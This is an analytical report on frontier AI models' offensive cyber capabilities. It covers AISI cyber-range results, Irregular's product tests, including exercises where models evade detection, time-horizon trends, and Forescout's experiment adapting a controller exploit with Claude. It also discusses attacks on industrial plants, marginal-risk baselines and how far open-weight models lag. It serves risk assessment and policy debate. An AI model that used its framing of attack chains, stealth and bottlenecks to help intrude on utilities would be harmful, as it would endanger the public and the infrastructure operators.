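| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

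Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable, at least on this range. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have such a streak only about 5% of the time, so Astra's true rate is probably higher.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly finished The Last Ones but failed Zero Energy every time. The two Astra models worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This matters more to an operator than speed, because a newcomer who has to supply the next idea whenever the agent gets stuck still needs training. These agents supplied their own ideas for 15 hours or more.

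### What made the test easier or harder

AISI attached a long list of caveats to the result. Several of them mean that the test was easier than an attack on a well-run company:

- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could get from the released versions.
- The protective software ran automatically, but no security team watched the network and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion.
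- AISI turned off a group of Windows security features because they didn't work well on simulated machines.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A network misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

The misconfiguration matters most for judging whether an outsider could do the same. AISI says the models in effect began from assumed compromise, as if somebody had already broken in. The runs therefore show what the models can do once inside, but provide much less evidence about whether they can get in. In the next version, AISI plans to isolate the network better and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside.

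It is harder to say whether the network's design helped or hindered the agent. Zero Energy is small and sits entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud identity services, real users or equipment left over from earlier decades. A larger network with cloud services might confuse an agent or expose it to better monitoring. But careless staff and forgotten machines usually help attackers, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

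AISI also regards the result as a minimum, because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve it. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so Zero Energy provides no value for the uplift ratio U. A success rate near 100% leaves little doubt that a newcomer with the same set-up would gain a great deal. A professional intruder might gain anything from a few saved hours to a route they would never have found alone, and the test can't show how much.

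Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Both judgements fit the evidence. Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, which was the attacker's biggest advantage there, and some companies don't monitor their networks either.

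### Irregular's tests on real products

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, in co-operation with OpenAI, and reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with AISI's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

Irregular's main suite, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. Irregular gives the model a verifiable objective but plants no weakness and sets no route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, some of them in widely used software. In one case, Irregular had disabled a protective layer that ordinary users would have, so the flaw would not have been enough for a full break-in on an ordinary user's system.

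Irregular had sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. Its higher score on Hard challenges than on Medium ones suggests that people are not very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for an AI agent. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges.

The two sets of results are compatible because Irregular and AISI tested different kinds of target. Many of Irregular's challenges test whether a model can break a particular product. In a network like Zero Energy, an agent can combine small weaknesses across many machines, so it may succeed even when every product is fairly secure. Zero Energy also had some protections turned off, and the models got a head start. "Hardened" has no standard meaning, and Irregular's article doesn't define "fully hardened", so the results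 don't show how the two sets of targets would compare on a common scale.

One of Irregular's smaller tests is relevant to the main gap in AISI's, which is that nobody was looking for the intruder. In short evasion exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra, the newer model, improved in the other areas. On longer scenarios that require a whole operation, from planning to recovery from mistakes, the average rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. A model that has become much better at finding a way through a network, but no better at staying hidden, would do especially well on a range where nobody is looking for it. The evasion exercises are brief, so they are only weak evidence about a long intrusion, but they give a reason to doubt that the Zero Energy success rate would hold against an alert security team.

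### Cyber time horizons

Ranges are expensive and AISI has only a few, so researchers follow progress across many models with a different measure, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by the time a human expert would need, not by how long the agent runs.

To calculate it, researchers collect tasks of different lengths, record how often the model succeeds at each and fit a curve. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, describes an early attempt that borrowed the method from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. In a simple version of the curve, the chance of success at a task that takes an expert time t is:

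p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon is one hour at 50% reliability but only 15 minutes at 80%, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its reliability level.

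Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. AISI, which prefers 80% reliability, estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so the trend did not depend on a single release. METR's figures for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

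AISI then had no tasks long enough to find the models' limits. The longest task in its collection takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

Researchers locate a model's horizon by finding where success begins to fall, so they need tasks that the model fails. If it passes every task, a larger h in the equation above always fits the data better, whether h is two days or two years. AISI could report that the newest models had exceeded the earlier trend, but not by how much, and it could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

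AISI had already limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, about a thirtieth of what GPT-6.2 Astra used in its median run on Zero Energy, because without the limit success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes old and new models comparable, but it understates what both can do, especially the new ones.

Longer tasks would help for a while, but someone has to establish how long they take people. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, with few timings for the six longest. Timing three experts on each of six 40-hour tasks would take 720 hours of skilled work, and the next models might complete those tasks too. METR (2026) expects many comparisons with human performance to stop being useful as models become very good, and argues that AI agents' scores should account for spending wherever more spending improves results.

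Two models can differ in cost even when both always succeed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have a 100% success rate on Zero Energy, but the median cost of a success fell from $429 to $168 with the newer model. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford about two and a half times as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra. This corresponds to throughput uplift, which lets the same people do more, and a test that reported only completions would not have shown it.

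### From an office network to a pumping station

Success on an office network matters for infrastructure because an intruder can start in a utility's offices and then look for a way into its control systems. Much of the early work in such an attack resembles what the agents did in The Last Ones and Zero Energy. A saboteur with an agent that can take over a hardened office network without help therefore needs much less computing skill, at least where nobody is monitoring the network closely.

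This does not show that the agent could control what happens at the pumps. In Zero Energy, the agents won by gaining administrative control of research computers. They did not have to work out what a valve does or keep a safety system from stopping the process, and AISI did not test whether they could. Failure on an industrial range can be just as hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-IT sections of AISI's industrial range before its engineering ability was tested.

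Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through a utility's office network and, once inside, a 5% chance of causing the intended physical effect. The overall chance of success is 0.5%. An agent that raises the first figure to 90% and leaves the second unchanged raises the overall chance to 4.5%, nine times as high. Further progress on office networks could add only another half a percentage point, because the overall chance can't exceed the 5% chance of causing the physical effect.

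The calculation assumes that the attacker wants a particular physical effect. An attacker who would accept any disruption needs less engineering. Staff may shut equipment down as a precaution after learning that an intruder has reached the office network, and careless scanning can crash an old controller even if the agent doesn't understand what the controller does. Office ranges don't record such accidents because they contain no equipment that could break.

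## Engineering knowledge as the remaining barrier

Industrial security specialists argue that reaching a plant's controllers is the easier part of an attack. Some controllers are connected directly to the internet, and many obey commands from anyone who can connect to them. Causing a specific kind of lasting damage requires knowledge of the individual plant, which is much harder to obtain. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017), in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, note that people have described exploiting industrial control systems as "both easy and impossible". Both descriptions can be right if "easy" refers to getting in and "impossible" to controlling what happens next.

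### Why reaching a controller is not enough

Cary and Cebul (2020) point out in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that two factories making the same item by the same process can have very different control systems, because their floor plans, suppliers and local regulations differ. An attack designed for one site therefore seldom succeeds at another without a lot of new work.

Specialists use the term *process comprehension* for a nearly complete understanding of a site. Someone who can switch off a pump at a pumping station still has to know which tank it fills, how long the tank's contents will last and whether a second pump will start automatically. An attacker who gets one of these wrong may cause nothing worse than an alarm. Cary and Cebul report that attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a target before acting.

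Safety systems limit the damage further. Some are computers that shut the process down when a reading passes a limit. Others are purely mechanical, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a pipe gets too high, and cannot be hacked because they have no network connection. An attack on the computerised kind can also trigger a shutdown by mistake. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia, but an error in their code made the safety system shut the plant down. Cary and Cebul say the attackers could otherwise have caused physical damage.

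Staff can also run many processes by hand. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) describes a ransomware attack on the control system of a water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota. Operators worked manually for about 16 hours while colleagues installed a replacement server, and the city said the water system remained safe throughout.

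Operators don't have to recognise an attack to limit its effects. In December 2025, an intruder spent about a week studying the network of a Polish plant that heats the homes of some 50,000 people, and then shut down its steam turbine. A contractor was doing maintenance at the time, so plant staff at first blamed its engineers. But CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* credits the operators' prompt response with keeping heat and electricity flowing to every customer. Machines also break down for ordinary reasons, so operators have practice in restarting them.

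### What attackers achieved in the second quarter of 2026

Recent attacks mostly fit the specialists' argument. *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a review by the ICS CERT team at the Russian security company Kaspersky, summarises about forty published accounts of attacks and malware. Most concern spying, theft or extortion on ordinary computers. Kaspersky classed only five as targeting industrial control systems, and only one of those describes wrecked machinery.

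| Target | What the attackers did | Physical result |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli food producer | Reprogrammed refrigeration controllers | Compressors destroyed |
| US water, energy and government sites | Stole controller files and falsified operators' displays | None described |
| Exposed controllers in 70 countries | Mostly read data from them | Not assessed |
| US fuel tank gauges | Altered readings | No damage, according to officials |
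| Israeli desalination and water plants | Wrote malware that does not work | None |

The review covers only what researchers chose to publish, so one in five is not a reliable estimate of how often such attacks succeed. It still shows that many attackers reach the equipment and then accomplish little. Kaspersky's researchers describe many of the attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

The attack on the food producer was an exception because the intruder understood refrigeration well enough to make the system destroy its own compressors. Engineers could not find identical replacements and spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that such knowledge, more than access or motive, determines whether an attack is a nuisance or causes serious damage. In another case involving the same group, the attacker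 changed refrigeration controller settings, but staff noticed before any products spoiled.

The desalination malware, which researchers named ZionSiphon, was at the other extreme. The malware deletes itself because of a mistake in the code that checks whether it has reached the right target. Darktrace, the security company that published the first analysis, thought a working version could cause significant damage. However, an analyst at Dragos, an industrial security company, concludes in *ZionSiphon* that the malware would fail even with that mistake corrected. The function meant to change the chlorine level looks for files that don't exist in real plants, and the code for communicating with controllers is incomplete or unrealistic. Dragos's more detailed objections are convincing because correcting the target check would not supply the missing functions.

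Dragos believes the developers used a language model to write ZionSiphon, and that the model guessed the file names. To make ZionSiphon work, the developers would need to study desalination and their chosen victim's process, which Dragos calls "easily months of effort". They would probably have to break into the plant first. The case is good evidence that a language model's guesses can't replace knowledge of a site, but weak evidence about the best agents, because nobody has identified the model or established how hard the developers tried.

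### What well-resourced attackers did differently

The most capable operations invested heavily in engineering. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. Cary and Cebul write that its makers reportedly tested it on many of the machines used in uranium enrichment. Few groups could obtain such equipment, let alone hire people who understood it.

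Researchers recently discovered an even older example, fast16, whose main components date from 2005. It introduced small errors into the software that engineers used to simulate physical processes, including nuclear explosions, without any obvious sign that the results were wrong. Its developers needed to understand weapons physics well enough to make the wrong results believable. Kaspersky ICS CERT contrasts this expertise with the crude attempts of 2026.

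### Harm that needs less engineering

Engineering knowledge is less of a barrier when the attacker will settle for any disruption. In April 2026, a student in Taiwan sent a false alarm over a railway's radio system and stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes. The trains' emergency braking worked as intended and caused the delay. The student needed to know about radios but not how to derail a train.

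Attacks on utilities can cause more than delays. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers in 2026 left operators at water and wastewater utilities in 12 US states temporarily unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities briefly suspended water service or had sewage floods. Kaspersky ICS CERT mentions a cyber incident in Køge, Denmark, that ruptured a main water pipe.

Attackers do not always need to understand the physical process fully, even to cut power. The malware behind the 2016 blackout in Kyiv searched the network for some of its targets, which made up for gaps in what the attackers knew. But the attackers failed to disable the grid's protective features, and the blackout did no lasting damage. So engineering knowledge is less of a barrier to brief disruption than to lasting damage. It is probably also less of a barrier at a small utility with simple equipment than at a refinery.

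### Tacit knowledge

Some of what engineers and operators know is *tacit*, meaning that they learned it by doing and seldom write it down. An experienced operator at a pumping station may hear that a pump is about to fail. She may also know that one level sensor reads too high after heavy rain, and allow for it without thinking. Someone could record the sensor's fault in a sentence, if they thought to, but it is difficult to describe how a failing pump sounds.

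Tacit knowledge is a problem for any outsider, human or agent, who has only documents. For example, if a repair crew fitted a bypass pipe and nobody added it to the drawings, an attacker relying on those drawings might close the main pipe and find that water still reached the town. ZionSiphon's developers lacked much more basic information. They didn't have the real file names, which are recorded on the plant's own computers.

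An attacker needs less tacit knowledge than an operator, because the operator has to keep a station running through storms, breakdowns and holidays, while the attacker needs only one way to make it fail. The attacker's difficulty is finding out in advance which of the details they don't know will matter.

### Forescout's experiment

In September 2026, the security company Forescout reported an experiment that gives some idea of how much expert help an agent needed with industrial equipment. Its researchers already had a working exploit (a program that uses a software flaw) for one industrial controller, and they asked Anthropic's Claude to adapt it to a related controller. Claude had analysis software, a copy of the second controller's built-in software and a real controller to test its work on.

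Claude soon crashed the controller, but running new instructions on it was much harder. Claude pursued false leads, and several sessions reached the limit of how much text the model could handle at once. The researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Opus 4.6 and told it to ask for help when unsure. They also pointed it to the relevant part of the software and helped it analyse individual functions. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's vice-president of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI did not build the exploit "entirely autonomously".

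The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. These figures exclude the earlier work and the researchers' pay. Once Claude and the researchers had found the main obstacle, Claude produced two working demonstrations in 12 minutes. Claude therefore needed help mostly with that obstacle, and a model that could get past it alone would need far less supervision.

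The researchers then asked Claude to extend the exploit so they could control the device remotely. One of its attempts permanently disabled the controller. An attacker who made the same mistake at a real plant would have lost access to that device and might have alerted the staff.

Forescout did not run the same task without AI, so the experiment gives no value for the uplift ratio U. The company concedes that one could argue the same researcher would have finished sooner and more cheaply alone, without damaging the controller. If so, U for that expert would be below 1. A newcomer might have had more to gain from AI, but could not have supplied the corrections that kept the work going.

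One success shows that the method can work under the conditions of the test, but not how often it would work or how long a different controller would have taken. Forescout sells protection for industrial networks and uses the article to promote its approach to automated defence, so it benefits if readers take the threat seriously. The details about the cost, the repeated human help and the ruined controller are more believable because they make the threat look smaller.

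The experiment tested skill with a controller's software but not knowledge of a plant, because Claude didn't have to work out what a connected pump or valve would do. It also used older models. Newer ones do much better on AISI's cyber ranges and would probably need less help with Forescout's task, although success on office networks doesn't establish that.

### How agents might acquire the knowledge

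Critics of the specialists' argument say that agents can learn engineering. Models can already draw on manuals and textbooks, and an agent inside a utility's network might find the plant's own records, which would spare it the guesses that ruined ZionSiphon. Help Net Security cites an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, as a sign that the gap is starting to close. A model pointed out an industrial gateway to the attacker there, though recognising a gateway takes much less knowledge than understanding the equipment behind it.

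Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI to make up for attackers' lack of expertise soon. It reasons that industrial companies are using public models for more and more OT tasks, and that the models are accumulating knowledge as a result. The second step is doubtful, because a model doesn't learn permanently from answering an engineer's question unless its developer later trains it on the conversation. Models could still gain the same knowledge from published documents or specialised training.

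Attackers could also use simulation to get past this barrier. Cary and Cebul predicted in 2020 that attackers would rehearse on machine-learning models trained on a plant's recorded readings, and that this would help advanced attackers but not less skilled ones. Their forecast predates today's general-purpose agents, which might build the simulation for a user who couldn't. An agent could then make thousands of failed attempts in the simulation without damaging equipment or alerting anyone.

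However, a simulation built from the drawings would also leave out the bypass pipe missing from them. Recorded readings might reveal the pipe, because the flows would not add up, but only if there were sensors in the right places. An attacker could fill the remaining gaps by trial and error on the real plant, but would risk being discovered. In 2014, malware that was only gathering information reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant and was detected as a result.

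Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the necessary knowledge is reflected in data that an intruder can reach. A modern plant with thousands of sensors and careful records may hold most of it on its computers. At an old pumping station that three people have run for decades, much of it may exist only in their heads.

### What would show that the barrier has fallen

In a convincing test, an agent would have to cause a specific, lasting physical effect at a plant it could not have seen in training. The plant would be simulated or built from expendable equipment, with working safety systems and operators who were watching and could take manual control. Engineering knowledge would no longer be a barrier for that kind of plant if newcomers with the agent usually succeeded without expert help, while newcomers with ordinary tools usually failed. Testers would need to repeat the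 exercise at several dissimilar plants, because any one plant might happen to resemble published examples. PLCBench and tests by the consultancy Booz Allen examine parts of this problem.

Testers could isolate the effect of unwritten knowledge by building two identical plants, one with complete and correct documents and one with documents that omit the bypass pipe and the faulty sensor. If an agent succeeded in 80% of attempts at the first and 10% at the second, missing site knowledge would still be a strong barrier. Similar success rates at both would suggest that the agent could discover what was missing from the documents. Testers could also log every human correction, which Forescout's article only summarises, to show how much of the success was due to the agent.

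Real attacks could also provide evidence, most clearly if a group with no industrial experience damaged equipment as it intended at several different plants, without months of preparation at each. Damage at one plant would be much weaker evidence, since the attack on the Israeli food producer shows that some attackers already have the necessary skill. Investigators would also need evidence that the group had used an agent, such as records of its sessions, because they could not tell from the damage alone where the attackers got their knowledge.

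## Counting only what the model adds to existing tools

An agent that knows a lot of engineering adds nothing to the danger facing a pumping station if an attacker could get the same help from a textbook, a free program or another company's model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for judging open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, by their *marginal risk*. This is the risk these models add beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search.

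The argument for this measure is that restrictions also harm legitimate users. A water utility can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending its plant records to an outside company, and researchers can examine the model in ways that a closed developer might not allow. A restriction that takes away these benefits protects nobody if attackers switch to something equally good.

Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who claims that a model is dangerous to name the threat and the likely attacker, and to describe the risk and the defences that existed before open models. The claimant should then give evidence of what open models add, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right about the danger, but they hadn't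 shown that open models increased it.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for the job and defenders could run the same searches and repair what they found. The facts have since changed. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working exploits for six releases of a widely used web browser at roughly $1,000 each. The method allows for such changes because evaluators must repeat the comparison whenever models or defences improve.

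### Subtracting what defenders gain

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 1% succeed, which gives ten successful attacks. A new agent would double their success rate, but defenders use the same agent to fix enough weaknesses to bring the rate back to 1%. The number of successful attacks stays at ten, so the marginal risk is zero even though the agent helps attackers a lot.

That total can hide large differences between targets. A software company may install a repair within days, while a plant may have to wait for its yearly shutdown, so the same agent could make the software company safer and the plant less safe. The 2024 analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, which is doubtful for a small water utility.

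Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They therefore put less emphasis on restricting access to models and more on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. They also expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. This is only partly reassuring, because organisations that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to fix the weaknesses found with it.

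### Choosing a baseline

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which one they used.

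The result can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose 2% of newcomers can map a station's control network with the tools of 2023, 38% can with the best model released last month, and 40% can with a new model. The new model adds 38 percentage points over the 2023 tools and two over last month's model, and its developer could truthfully report either figure.

Two points is the relevant figure when deciding whether to withhold this one model, because people who couldn't get it would use last month's model instead. The 38-point figure matters more to a government asking whether water systems need more protection. Developers should report both, since either figure alone could mislead someone making one of these decisions.

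Comparing a model with a competitor's raises particular problems. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly. A company could use it to justify weaker safeguards after a competitor released a similar model with fewer protections. To make the comparison, the company would need to know how capable the competitor's model was and how well its safeguards worked, but competitors keep some of that secret.

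Even with perfect information, weaker safeguards leave the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions always hold and think the third is unlikely to hold. For example, a saboteur might use one model to interpret plant drawings and another to write software.

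*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises a further problem with counting models that competitors have yet to release. If every company includes them in its baseline, each may take risks because it expects the others to do so.

### How small steps add up

Suppose that before AI, attackers seriously damaged a country's water systems once a decade, or 0.1 times a year, and that each new model raises that rate by 20% compared with the best model before it. A rule that allowed any increase below 25% would approve every release, but after twelve releases the rate would be about 0.9 times a year, about nine times the original rate.

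*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms. In the water example, the first release adds 0.02 attacks a year and the twelfth adds 0.15, although both are increases of 20%. Absolute figures make the growth easier to see, but a limit of 0.2 additional attacks a year for each release would still allow all twelve.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore calls for a stable threshold of tolerable risk, set before anyone calculates marginal risk. Without one, it warns, small increases could accumulate until someone releases an unacceptably dangerous technology, a "boiling frog" scenario. A ceiling of 0.5 attacks a year would have stopped the ninth release in the example. But enforcing the ceiling would require estimating the total, which is harder than comparing two models, and it would not bind a developer in a country that hadn't adopted it.

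The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the whole approach, calling it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. In the discussion of the post, its author imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With only two developers it would be 96%, so each of the three can say that it adds only about three percentage points to the risk.

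The arithmetic is correct for each developer acting alone, but it doesn't settle what all three should do. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every one of them liable. A company can use marginal risk to estimate what its own restraint would achieve. A low marginal risk gives a regulator much less reason to hold back, because a regulator can restrain all the companies at once.

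### How far open-weight models trail

The case for withholding a closed model depends on how soon people can download an equivalent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with the closed models that performed similarly and counts the months between their release dates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of many cyber benchmarks compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a third estimate, from Lyptus Research.

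| Measurement | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus Research, time horizons | Open models as a group | 5.7 |
| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The estimates agree fairly well, even though the researchers made them in very different ways. AISI puts less weight on its range result because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also cautioned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would reproduce the large jumps of April 2026.

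In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on security. He is probably right that restrictions on closed models can't work for long, but a delay of about six months can still be useful. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

How useful a warning is depends on how fast defenders can act. Suppose a group of plants can install repairs only during yearly shutdowns, which are spread evenly over the year. With six months' warning, half the plants could install a repair before an equivalent open-weight model was released. With four months, only a third could. A software company with automatic updates might need a few weeks' warning.

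An open-weight model can add risk even if it only matches the capability of last winter's closed models. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model, but developers lose these options once people have downloaded a model's weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks.

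A model can also add risk by being cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and, at advertised prices, $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same budget would therefore cover about 45 times as many of these tasks with DeepSeek, a difference that a comparison of capabilities alone would miss.

### Mythos as a test case

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws, and it limited access to selected organisations. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and considered finding flaws separately from exploiting them.

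To assess how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into its index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend.

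Epoch AI traced much of the disagreement to two sources of confusion. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic gave its partners a stronger one. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly *saturated*, meaning the best models scored so close to the maximum that their scores could differ only slightly. Newer and harder benchmarks showed a clear gap.

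The evidence on finding flaws looked more dramatic but was weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it, or 3.6 times the baseline, in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search. If the organisations were also spending 3.6 times as much on the search, they were finding no more flaws per dollar than before, and an older model might have produced the same rise.

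The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, had reportedly checked its code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But this is only one library, and finding little in clean code doesn't show how well the model would do in neglected code.

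Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws. The practical gain in finding them was unclear, and probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. To separate real progress from publicity, Epoch AI considered what earlier models could do for the same money. Most of the benchmarks in its review test work on software, so Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is weak evidence about whether it could help someone damage physical equipment such as a pump.

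Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that even an accidental open release of Mythos Preview would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a sudden change in risk. After a wave of critical flaws came to light in October 2026, he largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might have been the wrong word for the outcome. The wave is ambiguous evidence, because the count includes flaws that defenders find and repair.

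### Finding the bottleneck

How much a model adds also depends on which stage of an attack it improves. The table below breaks an invented attack into five stages and gives the chance that an attacker who reaches each stage completes it. Multiplying the five chances gives an overall chance of success of 0.9%. The last column shows the overall chance if the attacker were certain to complete that stage and the other four chances stayed the same.

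| Stage | Chance of success | Overall chance if perfected |
|---|---|---|
| Study the utility | 0.9 | 1.0% |
| Enter the office network | 0.8 | 1.1% |
| Reach the control network | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Take control of equipment | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Cause the intended physical effect | 0.05 | 18% |

An agent that perfected the first two stages would raise the attacker's overall chance of success from 0.9% to only 1.25%. The last stage is the *bottleneck*: raising the chance of success there from 0.05 to 0.3 would raise the overall chance to 5.4%, even though the attacker would still fail at that stage most of the time. Perfecting all four of the other stages would raise it only to 5%.

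Rodriguez and colleagues use bottleneck analysis to decide what to test. They assemble a "basket" of typical attack chains, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods, and test how far AI reduces the resources needed to overcome each chain's bottlenecks. They propose combining the results into one score, possibly a weighted average.

The weights in such an average matter a great deal. In the invented chain, the five success rates have a plain average of 0.55. An agent that perfects the first two stages raises it to 0.61, while one that improves the last stage to 0.3 raises it to 0.60. The first agent scores slightly higher but helps the attacker much less, because the chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the five rates.

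### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts can make up for a low overall chance of success, just as they can for an unreliable agent on a cyber range. If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.9% per attempt, ten attempts give a chance of 8.6% and a hundred give 60%. An agent that made attempts ten times cheaper could therefore be dangerous without improving any stage of the chain.

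That calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 0.05 at the last stage means that one attacker in twenty understands the plant and the other nineteen never will. A hundred attempts would almost certainly get any attacker through the first four stages at least once, but only the one in twenty who understands the plant could finish. The chance of success would level off at 5% instead of reaching 60%.

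Stages can depend on each other too. In the chain, the third and fourth stages each have a 0.5 chance of success, and multiplying them gives 0.25. That is correct if half of the attackers who pass the third stage also pass the fourth. But testers who measure the stages separately may get 0.5 for both because the same skilled half of attackers passes each one. The true chance of passing both is then 0.5, and the overall chance doubles to 1.8%. Multiplying can also overstate the chance, for instance if an intruder alerts defenders while getting through the third stage and they are ready at the fourth.

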